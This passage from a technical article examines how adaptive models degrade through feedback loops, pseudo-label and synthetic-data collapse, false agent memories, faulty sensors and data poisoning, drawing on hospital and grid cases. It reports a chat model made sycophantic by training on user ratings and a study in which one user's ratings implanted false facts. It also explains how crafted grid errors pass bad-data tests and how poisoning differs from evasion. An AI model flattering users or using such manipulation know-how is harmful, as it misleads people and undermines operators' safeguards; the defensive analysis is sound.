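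Some illustrative figures show why monitoring would miss this. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and, when everyone receives radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing ones survive six months. The model's AUROC is 0.60. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 30%, and the AUROC rises to 0.70 because the earlier deaths in that group make the model better at ranking patients.

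A fall in AUROC can also indicate success. If a hospital used to treat nobody and now treats high-risk patients effectively, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's, so the model's risk scores separate good outcomes from bad ones less well. An administrator who saw only the AUROC might withdraw a beneficial model.

Calibration has a similar problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if the model changed no treatment, or changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. Such a model is useless for treatment decisions. Their proofs assume two groups of patients and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or no one. They tested the results with numerical experiments, not patient records. Real treatment policies are more mixed, so a change in AUROC is harder to interpret than in the theory.

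In their view, the best check is a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and then compares patients' outcomes. Comparing outcomes before and after the model is introduced is weaker, because other policies and general trends may change at the same time.

### Holdout groups and their ethics

In the threshold example, staff would treat patients in a holdout group without the model's advice. These patients would still have bad outcomes at a rate of 0.4, and a model trained only on them would still give a score of 0.4. Random inspections help when outcomes are missing, but they can't replace a holdout group because they show only what happened after staff had acted.

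Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, calculate how large the group should be. If n of N people are held out, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost per person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost with a score trained on n people. A larger group makes the next score more accurate but leaves more people without one.

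They applied this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. With 400,000 pregnancies between updates, or five years' worth in a population of 5 million, the best group size was 10,271, about 2.6% of the pregnancies. A second method gave 13,313, with almost the same expected total of about 8,170 cases of pre-eclampsia. The exact size therefore matters little, though a group that is too large is safer than one that is too small. The original patient data were not available, so the researchers combined published figures with synthetic data.

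They also argue that holdout groups can be ethically preferable, because a holdout group confines the harm to a few people, whereas without one a biased score affects everyone. By their figures, roughly 15 to 30 more of the 10,271 women would develop pre-eclampsia without the score. Under their assumptions about drift and the value of accurate scores, the excess harm from naive updating, or from never updating, grows in proportion to the population. With a holdout group and suitably frequent updates, a population 1,000 times as large has only about 100 times the excess harm.

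That argument adds up harm across a population, but a patient in the holdout group may reasonably object to bearing it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that the objection grows stronger once clinicians rely on a tool and it becomes the standard of care, because withholding its output could then put patients at risk or unfairly reduce the care they receive. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that in some settings not even one person can go without a score, and that the hospital must then accept a less accurate model. They consider holdout groups easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay, where the harm is small and clinicians usually find the cases through ordinary care.

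Choosing the holdout group at random prevents staff from placing the burden on particular patients, and holding people out only for a short period before each update keeps the data recent. The hospital can't use patients who received a score but no treatment as a substitute, because they don't represent everyone else. Staff may also learn from the model which patients to worry about and apply that knowledge to the holdout group. Assigning separate staff to the two groups reduces this risk but is harder to organize.

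### Accounting for the intervention

An operator that knows what staff did and how well it worked can correct the records instead of withholding the model's advice. Suppose treated patients have a recorded risk of 0.1 and the operator believes treatment cuts risk by three-quarters. It would then estimate their untreated risk at 0.4. But if treatment actually cuts risk by only half, the true figure is 0.2, and the treated patients' outcomes would not reveal the mistake.

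Adding "treated" as an input to the model is unreliable. Clinicians tend to treat sicker patients, so the model may associate treatment with higher risk, which Ansari and colleagues warn can make the problem worse. Liley and colleagues prefer to record patients' features again after the intervention and train on those features and the outcomes that follow. They also propose prescribing exactly what staff must do at each score, so that analysts know how the features changed. This takes discretion away from clinicians and doesn't easily cover effects on features that nobody records.

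Ansari and colleagues use causal estimates to monitor a model after it is introduced. They multiply the effect of treatment on treated patients by the treatment rate, before and after the introduction, and take the difference as the model's effect on outcomes. They use this to estimate how many bad outcomes the model's alerts prevented, and add those back before calculating accuracy.

For example, suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 100 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate. Treating the flagged patients prevents 60 of those 100 cases. In the records, only 40 of the 200 alerts (20%) look correct, and the model seems to have caught 40 of the 60 patients who deteriorated (67%). Counting the 60 prevented cases gives the true figures of 100 out of 200 (50%) and 100 out of 120 (83%).

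In simulations, a rise of 16 percentage points in the treatment rate made the observed share of alerts that were correct about 65% lower than its true value, and the observed share of cases caught about 40% lower. The corrected estimates closely followed the true values. The method requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, which depends on the untestable assumption that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome. It also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts, and it handles only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient. It can prevent a hospital from retraining a model that still works, but it doesn't by itself produce a better model.

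### From hospitals to grids and maintenance

The recursion applies wherever people act to prevent what a model predicts, but its strength varies. An ordinary forecast of electricity demand has little effect on how much power households use, so b is close to zero and naive retraining is mostly safe from this problem. But if a forecast of 1,000 megawatts leads an operator to pay customers to use 50 megawatts less, the meters record 950, and a model trained on that figure will underestimate the next such peak. The operator can add the 50 megawatts back if it has measured the reduction, although that measurement depends on an estimate of what customers would otherwise have used.

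Predictive maintenance is closer to the threshold example. Replacing a part usually removes nearly all of its immediate risk, so the feedback can be stronger than in medicine. If a utility recorded every replaced part as healthy, its model could alternate between recommending too many replacements and too few. The percentages from the intensive-care simulations don't apply here, because they depend on how clinicians respond and how well medical treatment works.

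Engineers have some advantages over doctors. Work orders usually record what a crew did and when, and the wear on a removed part partly shows what would have happened if it had not been replaced. Doctors can rarely learn what would have happened to a patient without treatment. A utility can also run spare parts to failure on a test rig, though conditions there may differ from those in service.

Holdout groups raise different ethical questions when they consist of machines. Leaving a flagged pump in service may be acceptable if a second pump can take over, but not if the pump is a hospital's only water supply. A utility can therefore hold out only equipment whose failure it can tolerate, and what it learns may not apply to more critical equipment. The calculations for holdout groups also treat cases as independent, but one machine's failure can overload its neighbours.

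The trade-off is worse for small fleets. If a model's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of training cases, the best size for a holdout group grows with the square root of the population. Scaling down the pre-eclampsia result in this way gives a holdout group of about 1,000 pumps in a fleet of 4,000. The true figure would depend on the consequences of failure and how hard it is to predict, but few utilities could leave so many machines without the model's advice. For most, detailed maintenance records and examination of removed parts are more practical.

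## Learning from a model's own outputs and stored experience

After a hospital acts on a risk score, its records still show whether the patient fell ill, which is information the model did not produce. Other adaptive models learn partly or wholly from their own outputs, such as labels they assigned, reports they wrote or lessons they stored. Repeated retraining can settle on a stable signal when part of each outcome is independent of the model. A model's own outputs have no independent part, so nothing in that data corrects its errors.

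### Confident guesses as labels

A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction, treated as the correct answer during training. Engineers use pseudo-labels when true outcomes are late or missing. In test-time adaptation, a deployed model updates itself on the unlabelled data it is processing, often with pseudo-labels, to cope with changes such as a camera lens getting dirty. Retraining an anomaly detector only on readings that raised no alarm is a simple form of pseudo-labelling, because the absence of an alarm serves as the label "normal".

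Suppose a leak detector gives a reading a 0.6 probability of being normal. Training on that probability as the label would change nothing, because it matches the prediction. But if the program rounds the label up to 1, a definite "normal", the error is 0.4 and the update raises the probability. If each update adds half the error to a parameter that shifts the log-odds of every reading, ten updates on similar readings raise the probability from 0.6 to about 0.85 without any new evidence.

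The shift also means that a reading that originally had a 0.3 probability of being normal, and so counted as a leak, now has a probability of 0.61. It becomes another "normal" example and pushes the parameter further in the same direction. If this continues, the detector ends up labelling everything normal. Researchers call this collapse. When a model with many classes collapses, it predicts only a few of them.

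*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) measured collapse on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur. The system used two copies of a model, a "teacher" that supplied pseudo-labels and a "student" that learned from them. The teacher's parameters were a running average of the student's. In each stage of the test, about 84% of the images came from 50 classes, which changed from stage to stage.

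The fix keeps the latest 1,024 predictions and rescales them so that every class receives about the same total probability. The student is then trained partly on these balanced labels. The table shows the average error over three runs.

| Speed of adaptation | Ordinary pseudo-labels | Balanced pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 86.8% | 48.1% |
| Medium | 48.3% | 42.9% |
| Slow | 47.5% | 49.1% |

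At the fast setting, two of the three runs with ordinary pseudo-labels collapsed, and none did with balanced ones. The collapsed models also lost earlier abilities. After fast adaptation, the average error on undamaged photographs was 76.4% with ordinary pseudo-labels and 21.1% with balanced ones. Confidence was no use as a warning sign, since in a separate test of fast adaptation the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy averaged 73 percentage points. A method that learns only from samples it selects as reliable and varied still collapsed in four of eight runs under aggressive adaptation, but in none once the researchers added balancing.

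Balancing slightly increased the error at the slow setting, where adaptation was already stable and the classes were not equally common. Assuming equal classes is a bigger problem in infrastructure, where normal readings may outnumber faults by thousands to one. Equal balancing would push a two-class detector towards labelling half its readings as faults. Using the true proportions gave somewhat lower errors than assuming equal ones, but an operator rarely knows the true proportions for unusual faults. Not knowing them also makes it hard to monitor for collapse. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that without true labels, nobody can tell whether lopsided predictions come from a collapsed model or from lopsided data.

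*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that updating the teacher by slow averaging only postpones collapse, much as a forgetting factor close to 1 delays the effect of a steady error without removing it. Keeping the teacher's parameters fixed prevented collapse, and the student could still become more accurate than the teacher. A plant could likewise use a locked model to supply the labels.

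Amar and Lindenbaum tested only image classification, with artificially skewed data. Sensor readings in a water plant or power grid may be harder to adapt to, because each closely resembles the last, and such correlation is known to cause collapse.

### Training on generated data

A model can also produce the training data for its successor. Suppose one X-ray report in 1,000 mentions a certain rare condition, and a model learns to write reports from a sample of 1,000. There is a 37% chance that no report in the sample mentions the condition, in which case a model that exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data will never mention it. If each later model learns only from 1,000 reports generated by the previous one, the condition can disappear in any generation and cannot return. The chance that it has disappeared rises to 53% by the second generation and 69% by the fourth.

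Chance alone causes this loss, and a generator that favours typical outputs speeds it up. Suppose the generated reports contain only half as many rare cases as the data the model learned from. After four generations, one-sixteenth of the original share is left. If a fraction r of each new training set consists of original data, the share of rare cases instead settles at

r / (1 − 0.5(1 − r))

of its true value. This is 40% when a quarter of the data is original, and 86% when three-quarters is. The original records limit the loss because they keep resupplying the cases that the generator drops.

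According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), model collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but adding real data in every generation can mitigate it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that stability also depends on the quality of the first model and on how the training sample size changes. Researchers still disagree about whether adding real data is always enough, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persisted despite it.

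In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training medical models on AI-generated data. In one experiment, they trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays, then trained each successor on its predecessor's reports, paired with the same real images. Over four generations, the vocabulary fell from 8,186 distinct words to 94, and detection of critical findings fell from 80% to 8%. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" despite serious disease, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

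Some of the detailed results are hard to reconcile, so the overall decline is more convincing than any single percentage. According to the article, for example, detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) fell from 82% to 30%, but the last model reported the condition in 95% of all images. The study also tested a worst case, in which nobody corrected the reports and the later models were trained without any original ones. In related experiments on report text, mixing in real reports slowed the decline and filtering the synthetic ones for quality helped further, but producing more synthetic reports did not prevent it.

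Hospitals already have the conditions for such a loop. He et al. cite figures that 31.5% of US hospitals had deployed generative AI in clinical work and another 24.7% planned to do so soon. AI-drafted text enters patients' records, and developers may later train other models on those records. The researchers did not measure how much generated text is in existing training sets, so their error rates describe a laboratory experiment rather than current hospital practice. Doctors who carefully correct drafts also add fresh observations to the record.

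In grids and waterworks, the closest equivalent is software that fills gaps in the historian with estimates, which tend to resemble ordinary days. If meters fail mostly during storms and hard frosts, gap-filling removes the extremes that are most important for training a forecasting model.

### Memories that steer later decisions

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps using tools, such as a database or a work-order system. Many agents keep a memory of past tasks or of written lessons drawn from them. When a new task arrives, software retrieves the most similar entries and adds them to the model's input. The agent's behaviour can therefore change without any change to the model's parameters.

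Suppose a maintenance agent at a water utility finds that a vibration alarm on pump 3 came from a loose sensor, and stores the lesson that such alarms are sensor faults. Months later, a bearing starts to wear and triggers the same alarm. The software retrieves the lesson, the agent advises against an inspection, and the log records another dismissed alarm. The agent may then generalize from that log to every pump of the same type.

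*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of deciding what to store. It tested three agents on recorded data: one answered 2,392 questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path in 2,000 traffic situations, and one classified 1,200 samples of network traffic by type of attack. Each agent started with 100 to 180 stored examples. The table shows the error rates.

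| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 83.1% | 59.5% | 39.8% |
| Every completed task | 87.0% | 67.5% | 40.0% |
| Tasks a language model approved | 68.7% | 63.0% | 39.3% |
| Tasks that matched the known answer | 61.1% | 49.1% | 36.7% |

The agent performed worse when it stored everything than when it stored nothing new, and the difference was clear in two of the three cases. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output, including its mistakes. When the researchers replaced the retrieved driving plans with correct ones, performance improved immediately. With unfiltered or loosely filtered memories, the gap between the original and corrected versions then widened as the test went on. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than today's models,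 so the differences between policies are more informative than the error rates.

Deleting a false lesson from an agent's memory may not remove its effects, because there are still records of tasks the agent carried out under the lesson's influence. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call the return of an error through such records "error reproduction". They found statistical associations consistent with error reproduction but did not prove that one false lesson caused the next. In a controlled test of the lessons' immediate effect, an agent succeeded on 23% of 30 tasks with no lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with false ones.

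They also compared keeping lessons across tasks with writing a new lesson for each task from the stored records and discarding it afterward. On simulated household tasks, switching to the second method raised one model's success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% and a stronger model's from 92.7% to 96.0%.

An error can also persist in an agent's memory after it stops appearing in the agent's replies. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted one false statement at the third turn of simulated 15-turn conversations. With one of the two models they tested, this raised the share of replies containing the error by 58 percentage points at the next turn, but by 4 points at the last. Direct questions could still bring the error out after it had faded from ordinary replies. The error lasted longer in a memory of separate entries than in one that software continually rewrote.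 Correcting the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining effect, correcting the conversation removed 27.5%, and correcting both removed 98.3%.

These experiments used recorded data or simulated tasks, so they don't show how often false memories affect decisions in working infrastructure. Because language models in OT settings typically run at the business levels, a false memory would probably affect the equipment indirectly, through a maintenance plan or advice to staff.

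### User ratings and learned simulators

User ratings depend partly on a model's own outputs, because people rate what the model shows them, and they may approve of answers that are inaccurate. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this made the model excessively agreeable, and it validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The new version had done well on standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began a rollback within days.

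The trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had shaped the training. A control room could repeat the mistake by training an alarm system on operators' ratings. Operators may mark correct but inconvenient alarms as unhelpful, and the system would then learn to raise fewer of them.

Ratings are also open to manipulation. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in laboratory tests on small language models that one ordinary user's ratings could implant false facts in a model retrained on feedback, without noticeably lowering its general test scores.

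A learned simulator, or world model, predicts the result of each possible action, so a controller can practise on simulated experience instead of real equipment. However, the controller selects actions that score well in the simulator, including some whose results the simulator overestimates. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the simulator's errors in scoring them are independent with a standard deviation of 1 unit. On average, the action that looks best will appear about 1.5 units better than it is.

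Attackers can cause such errors deliberately by supplying false or manipulated data. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that errors can persist through later updates and that a controller may retain a simulator's biases after it stops using the simulator. They also caution that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety. Engineers can write down and check the assumptions of a simulator built from physical equations, whereas a learned simulator depends on its data covering the relevant conditions.

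Researchers have used learned simulators with physical robots and for predicting road scenes. The results may not carry over to power or water plants, because operators have few recordings of the emergencies they would most want to simulate.

### Source tags, expiry and independent measurement

A source tag records whether a value is a measurement, an estimate or a model's output. If the historian stores these tags, a training program can leave out gap-filled readings or give them less weight. An agent's memory needs more detail than a source tag provides. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues describe task records that list the lessons present in the agent's input at the time. If the utility finds that the lesson about pump 3 is false, it can use these lists to find later records to review. The lists don't show whether the lesson influenced a decision, and a tag cannot show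 whether a record is true.

Expiry limits how long an unnoticed error can remain in use. Xiong and colleagues found that deleting rarely retrieved entries cut the hospital-records agent's memory from 1,012 entries to 302 with almost no change in accuracy. But this policy could also remove instructions for an emergency that occurs once in ten years, so an operator should exempt those instructions and review them on a schedule.

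Deleting stored entries that had led to poor results helped only when the judge was reliable. For network attacks, deletion lowered the error rate from 36.7% to 32.3% when the judge had the correct answers, but raised it from 39.3% to 46.9% when the judge was a language model.

Independent confirmation is the strongest of these safeguards because it brings in information that the model did not produce. Suppose 10% of an agent's proposed lessons are false, and a check accepts 95% of the true ones. If it also accepts 5% of the false ones, about 0.6% of the stored lessons will be false. If the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent and accepts half of the false ones, 5.5% will be false. A second language model reading the same maintenance log may make those same mistakes. For pump 3, a reading from a separate vibration sensor or an inspection of the bearing would be a better check. Until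 one of these confirms the lesson, the agent can show it to staff as unverified, but should not use it to cancel an inspection.

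## Faulty sensors and wrong labels

An independent measurement can correct a model only if the sensor works and someone records the result correctly. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, distinguishes faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it sending wrong data. The most common faults that produce wrong data are isolated outliers, spikes, heavy noise, readings stuck at one value, and drift, in which the error grows slowly. A miscalibrated sensor has a steady error from the start.

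A stuck reading is hard to spot because its value is plausible. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, the level gauge on a petrol tank stuck at 3:05 one morning in December 2005 while the tank kept filling. All three of the gauge's alarms depended on that reading, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch was inoperable, and the tank overflowed at 5:37, causing a huge explosion. According to *Buncefield*, an account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards, the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, but the site's defect log did not record this. A maintenance model trained on that log would have learned that the gauge was reliable, though no system at Buncefield learned from data.

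Clock errors attach correct values to the wrong times. Suppose a water meter's clock is an hour slow, and hourly demand rises by 60 cubic metres each hour in the evening, then falls at the same rate. The hourly records will be 60 cubic metres too high during the rise and 60 too low during the fall. The daily total barely changes, so checking totals won't reveal the error. Phasor measurement units, which compare the voltage and current waves at distant points in a grid, need far more accurate timing. On a 60-hertz grid, a clock error of one millisecond shifts the measured angle of the wave by 21.6 degrees. Srivastava (2015) lists bad timestamps and lost GPS synchronisation among these units' data problems, along with repeated values and bias.

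Software may also fill gaps with invented values. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) describes equipment that inserts a filler value for missing phasor data and sets a warning flag, but these flags don't identify all bad data. *A multi criteria method for continuous PMU data quality evaluation* (2026) reports the same problem on the Brazilian grid, where some outliers passed a filter that relied on flags alone. Interpolation, which draws a line between the readings on either side of a gap, is riskiest when something happens during the gap. If the frequency dips and recovers within two missing seconds, the filled record shows a steady frequency.

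### Measured rates in grid and wind-farm records

Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Synchrophasor System Data Quality*, examined two years of archived data from 188 phasor units in three US grids. Most units were missing 5% to 20% of their data, and some were missing more. Values outside the normal range were also common.

Maintenance logs can contain wrong labels. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (Malyi, Shek and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 16,316 records from 31 wind farms against the technicians' notes. In one record, a crew had replaced worn brake pads in the drive train, but the job was labelled "Hydraulic Systems".

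| Problem | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No code for the system repaired | 1,251 of 16,316 | 7.7% |
| Blade-angle repairs filed under broader headings | 1,105 of 16,316 | 6.8% |
| Other system codes the model flagged as doubtful | 628 of 13,960 | 4.5% |
| Maintenance type changed | 3,997 of 16,316 | 24.5% |

The original records had only two maintenance types and the new scheme had six, so many of the changes counted in the last figure reflect new definitions rather than errors. The corrections were also imperfect. One of the researchers checked a sample of 800 records and approved 94.8% of the final system codes and 87.3% of the maintenance types.

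Even a few wrong labels can do harm when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pumps fail, and staff mislabel 2% of all the pumps at random. They record two failed pumps as healthy and 198 healthy pumps as failed, so two-thirds of the 296 recorded failures are false. A model trained on these records would overstate the average risk about threefold. With enough data, it could still rank the pumps correctly, but only if the mistakes were random. The labeling mistakes in the blade-angle repairs were not random, because they resulted from the way the company coded its work.

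### The contamination model and the breakdown point

Statisticians often describe faulty data with the contamination model. A fraction 1 − ε of the records follows the true distribution P, and the remaining fraction ε follows some other distribution Q, which can be anything:

(1 − ε)P + εQ

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of records that, if replaced with arbitrary values, can move the estimate as far as you like from the truth. Suppose the liquid in a tank is 2 metres deep, and five sensors measure its depth as 2.00, 2.01, 1.99, 2.02 and 9.99 metres. The mean is 3.60, and a larger error in the last sensor would move it further. The median is 2.01 and stays there however high the last sensor reads.

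Now suppose a technician has calibrated three of the sensors against the same faulty reference, so that each reads a metre too high. The readings are 2.00, 2.01, 2.99, 3.02 and 3.00, and the median is 2.99.

| Estimate | One faulty sensor | Three sensors a metre too high |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.60 | 2.60 |
| Median | 2.01 | 2.99 |
| Trimmed mean (drops the highest and lowest) | 2.01 | 2.67 |
| Huber estimate (limit of 0.05) | 2.02 | 2.97 |

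A single bad reading can make the mean arbitrarily wrong, however many sensors there are, so the mean's breakdown point approaches zero as the number of sensors grows. With five sensors, the median tolerates two arbitrary readings, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest readings tolerates one. When most sensors share a fault, the median falls among the faulty readings and is less accurate than the mean.

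The fraction ε also depends on which data a model learns from. If one meter in 100 is broken, ε is 1% for a model trained on all the meters, but 100% for a model trained on that meter alone.

### Huber loss and trimming as training rules

Ordinary training minimises squared error, so a record's influence grows in proportion to its error r. The Huber loss puts a ceiling on that influence. For a chosen limit δ, the loss is

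- ½r² if the error is no larger than δ
- δ|r| − ½δ² if it is larger

In a running average with a forgetting factor of 0.99, a Huber limit of 10 reduces the effect of one record that is wrong by 50 units from 0.5 to 0.1. The limit does not reduce the effect of a run of records that are each wrong by 5, because those errors are below it, and it does not speed up recovery afterwards.

A lower limit gives more protection but makes poorer use of clean data. *Distributed Robust Power System State Estimation* (2012) uses a limit of 1.34 standard deviations, which keeps 95% of the efficiency of ordinary least squares when errors follow a bell curve, so the estimator needs about 5% more clean records to reach the same precision.

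To apply a trimmed mean to a batch, the training program calculates the change that each record would make to a given parameter, discards the largest and smallest 5% of these changes, and averages the rest. If at most 5% of the records are corrupted, they can move the parameter only a limited distance in that batch, however wrong they are. Small errors can still accumulate over the many batches an adaptive model processes, so it needs separate guarantees for the whole sequence.

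The Huber loss limits the prediction error in each update, but not the input that multiplies it. If a sensor reports an input 100 times too large, the update can still be 100 times larger than the designer intended.

Neither rule protects a finished model from bad inputs when it makes a forecast. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) simulated eight input faults, including drift, stuck readings and timing errors, on data from a wind turbine, an electricity transformer, air-quality monitors and motorway sensors. The forecasting model with the lowest error on clean traffic data had the second-largest relative loss of accuracy under faults. None of the seven remedies the researchers tried, including a robust loss, helped consistently across models and datasets. Training on simulated faults helped with traffic data, where missing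 and stuck readings did the most damage. The benchmark used standard fault sizes, so it doesn't estimate how often such losses of accuracy occur in service.

### How grid operators screen measurements

Grid operators can check their meters against each other because physical laws connect the readings. They do this through state estimation, which finds the voltages across the network that best explain all the measurements. A simplified version is

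z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings and x is the unknown state of the grid. The matrix H gives what each meter should read in any state, and e is the list of measurement errors. If all meters are equally precise, the least-squares estimate is x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz. The residuals, r = z − Hx̂, are the actual readings minus those the estimate implies.

*Monitoring and Optimization for Power Grids* (2013) describes two traditional tests for bad data. The chi-square test adds up the squared residuals and signals bad data if the total is too large. The second test looks for the bad reading by dividing each residual by its expected standard deviation. If the largest result exceeds a threshold, the operator discards that reading, estimates the state again and repeats the test. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes an alternative to discarding the reading,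 which is to correct it by subtracting the estimated error.

Suppose three identical lines connect substations A, B and C. Five meters, whose errors each have a standard deviation of 2 megawatts, measure the line flows and the power that A and B supply. The meter on the line from A to C reads 24 megawatts too high, and the others are exactly right.

| Meter | Reading | Estimate | Residual | Size in standard deviations |
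|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow from A to C | 124 | 107 | 17 | 10.1 |
| Flow from B to C | 60 | 65 | −5 | 3.0 |
| Flow from A to B | 40 | 42 | −2 | 1.1 |
| Supply at A | 140 | 149 | −9 | 7.3 |
| Supply at B | 20 | 23 | −3 | 2.4 |

The single fault distorts all five estimates and makes the correct meter at A look suspect, so the operator removes only the worst reading each time. Once the faulty reading is gone, the other four agree exactly and give the true flow of 100 from A to C.

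When many readings are bad, the first estimate can be too distorted to show which ones to remove. *Boundary Defense against Cyber Threat for Power System Operation* (2019) found this in simulations where all the measurements on some lines were wrong, and got better results by estimating the state and the errors together. *Contextual Robust State Estimation in Distribution Systems with Real-Time Unobservability* (2025) recommends screening the readings before estimation because this takes less computation and is more reliable than re-estimating repeatedly.

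Learned estimators can cope with an increase in scattered errors. In *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* (2025), raising the share of outliers from 15% to 30% did little harm to one such estimator. Setting every reading at 15% of the grid's nodes to zero, as a communication failure might, caused noticeably larger errors on large grids.

### Errors that leave the residuals unchanged

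Some errors pass the residual tests whatever their size. Suppose the errors in the readings have the form Hc, where c is any change in the state. The readings become

z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

The meters would give exactly these readings if the grid were in state x + c, so the estimate shifts by c and the residuals stay the same.

In the three-substation example, the readings 124, 60, 64, 188 and −4 are of this kind. Four of the five are wrong, but all five are consistent with one another, so every residual is zero. A model trained on them would learn that A supplied 188 megawatts when it actually supplied 140.

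Independent faults in several meters rarely line up this way. But a single faulty meter goes undetected if there is no other reading to check it against. With only the two meters on the lines into C, for instance, there are two readings and two unknowns, so the estimate fits both readings however wrong they are. Engineers call such a reading a critical measurement, and its residual is always zero. Two related faults can also go undetected. In a small simulation in *SOCP Convex Relaxation-Based Simultaneous State Estimation and Bad Data Identification* (2018), the largest-residual test missed two bad readings whose errors agreed. An attacker who knows H could also choose errors that fit.

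H itself may be wrong. If a circuit breaker is open but the control centre has it recorded as closed, correct readings can produce large residuals, and the test may discard them.

### Rare events that look like faults

Removing outliers can also remove the events a model most needs to learn. If 1,000 flow records include two burst pipes, discarding the most extreme 1% will probably remove both. The Huber loss keeps extreme records but reduces their influence. With a threshold of 10 units, a heatwave that raises demand 60 units above the prediction has a sixth of the influence on the fit that it would have under squared error.

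Cleaning rules for grid data involve the same trade-off. *Learning-Based Real-Time Event Identification Using Rich Real PMU Data* (2020), which uses data from 440 phasor measurement units, warns that a model can mistake bad data for grid disturbances. The study therefore excludes any event with more than 5% of its data bad or missing, and interpolates the remaining gaps. This rule would leave out the most severe disturbances if they also interrupt communications. *Power System Event Identification based on Deep Neural Network with Information Loading* (2020) treats readings outside set ranges as missing and replaces them with estimates, which is safe only if the ranges are wide enough to include real emergencies.

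An operator can set suspicious records aside, keep the original values, and decide later whether to train on them. Readings from neighbouring sensors often show whether a sensor is faulty. A burst pipe lowers the pressure at several points, whereas a broken pressure sensor usually changes only its own reading.

### Physical models and independent sensors

Sensors that agree may still share a fault. This happened at Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric storage plant in Missouri that pumped water up to a hilltop reservoir. Three pressure sensors measured the reservoir's level from inside protective pipes that were not firmly anchored. In September 2005, staff found the water closer to the top of the wall than the readings indicated. One sensor read a foot higher than the other two, so staff dropped it from the average and added 0.4 feet to the result.

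Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, concluded that the pipes had moved, which lifted the sensors and made them read low. On 14 December the system showed a water level of 1,593.7 feet while water was spilling over a wall whose lowest point was 1,597 feet, and the dam failed. The two sensors that agreed were both wrong, though it isn't clear that the discarded one was accurate.

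The indicated level looked normal because staff and automatic controls used that same reading to decide when to stop the pumps. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) notes that control loops can mask faults in this way. If a thermostat reads two degrees low, the heating runs until the thermostat shows the set temperature, and the fault appears only in the energy bill.

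Two other checks could have exposed the problem at Taum Sauk. The day before, a pressure gauge in the power station had shown a level 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir sensors did. The gauge was less precise and could measure the level only when the pumps and turbines were idle, but it did not depend on the loose pipes. The other check was to compare the indicated level with the amount of water being pumped. During the last night of pumping, the level stayed flat for 12 minutes with both pumps running, when it should have risen by about two feet.

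The same kind of check would have worked at Buncefield. The pipeline was delivering 550 cubic metres of petrol an hour before a late increase, and at that rate about 1,400 cubic metres would have entered the tank while its gauge showed no change. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that the gauge system could compare the intended and actual movement of the level, but that staff had apparently not set this up correctly for the tank.

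A physical model shows that readings conflict, but it doesn't always show why. If a flow meter registers water entering a tank but the level reading doesn't rise, the level sensor may be stuck, the flow meter may be wrong, or the tank may be leaking. Retraining should therefore wait for an inspection.

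## Deliberate poisoning of retraining data

Faults produce errors regardless of which checks are in place, but an attacker who knows the checks can choose false readings that pass them and still change what a model learns.

### Poisoning and evasion

Data poisoning changes the model, whereas an evasion attacker looks for an input that the unchanged model misjudges. For example, an intruder might try to make a water tank overflow by reporting a low level. To do this by evasion, the intruder needs false readings that the plant's anomaly detector already accepts. Poisoning changes the detector beforehand so that it accepts readings it would once have flagged. Freezing a model prevents poisoning after deployment, but the model can still be evaded.

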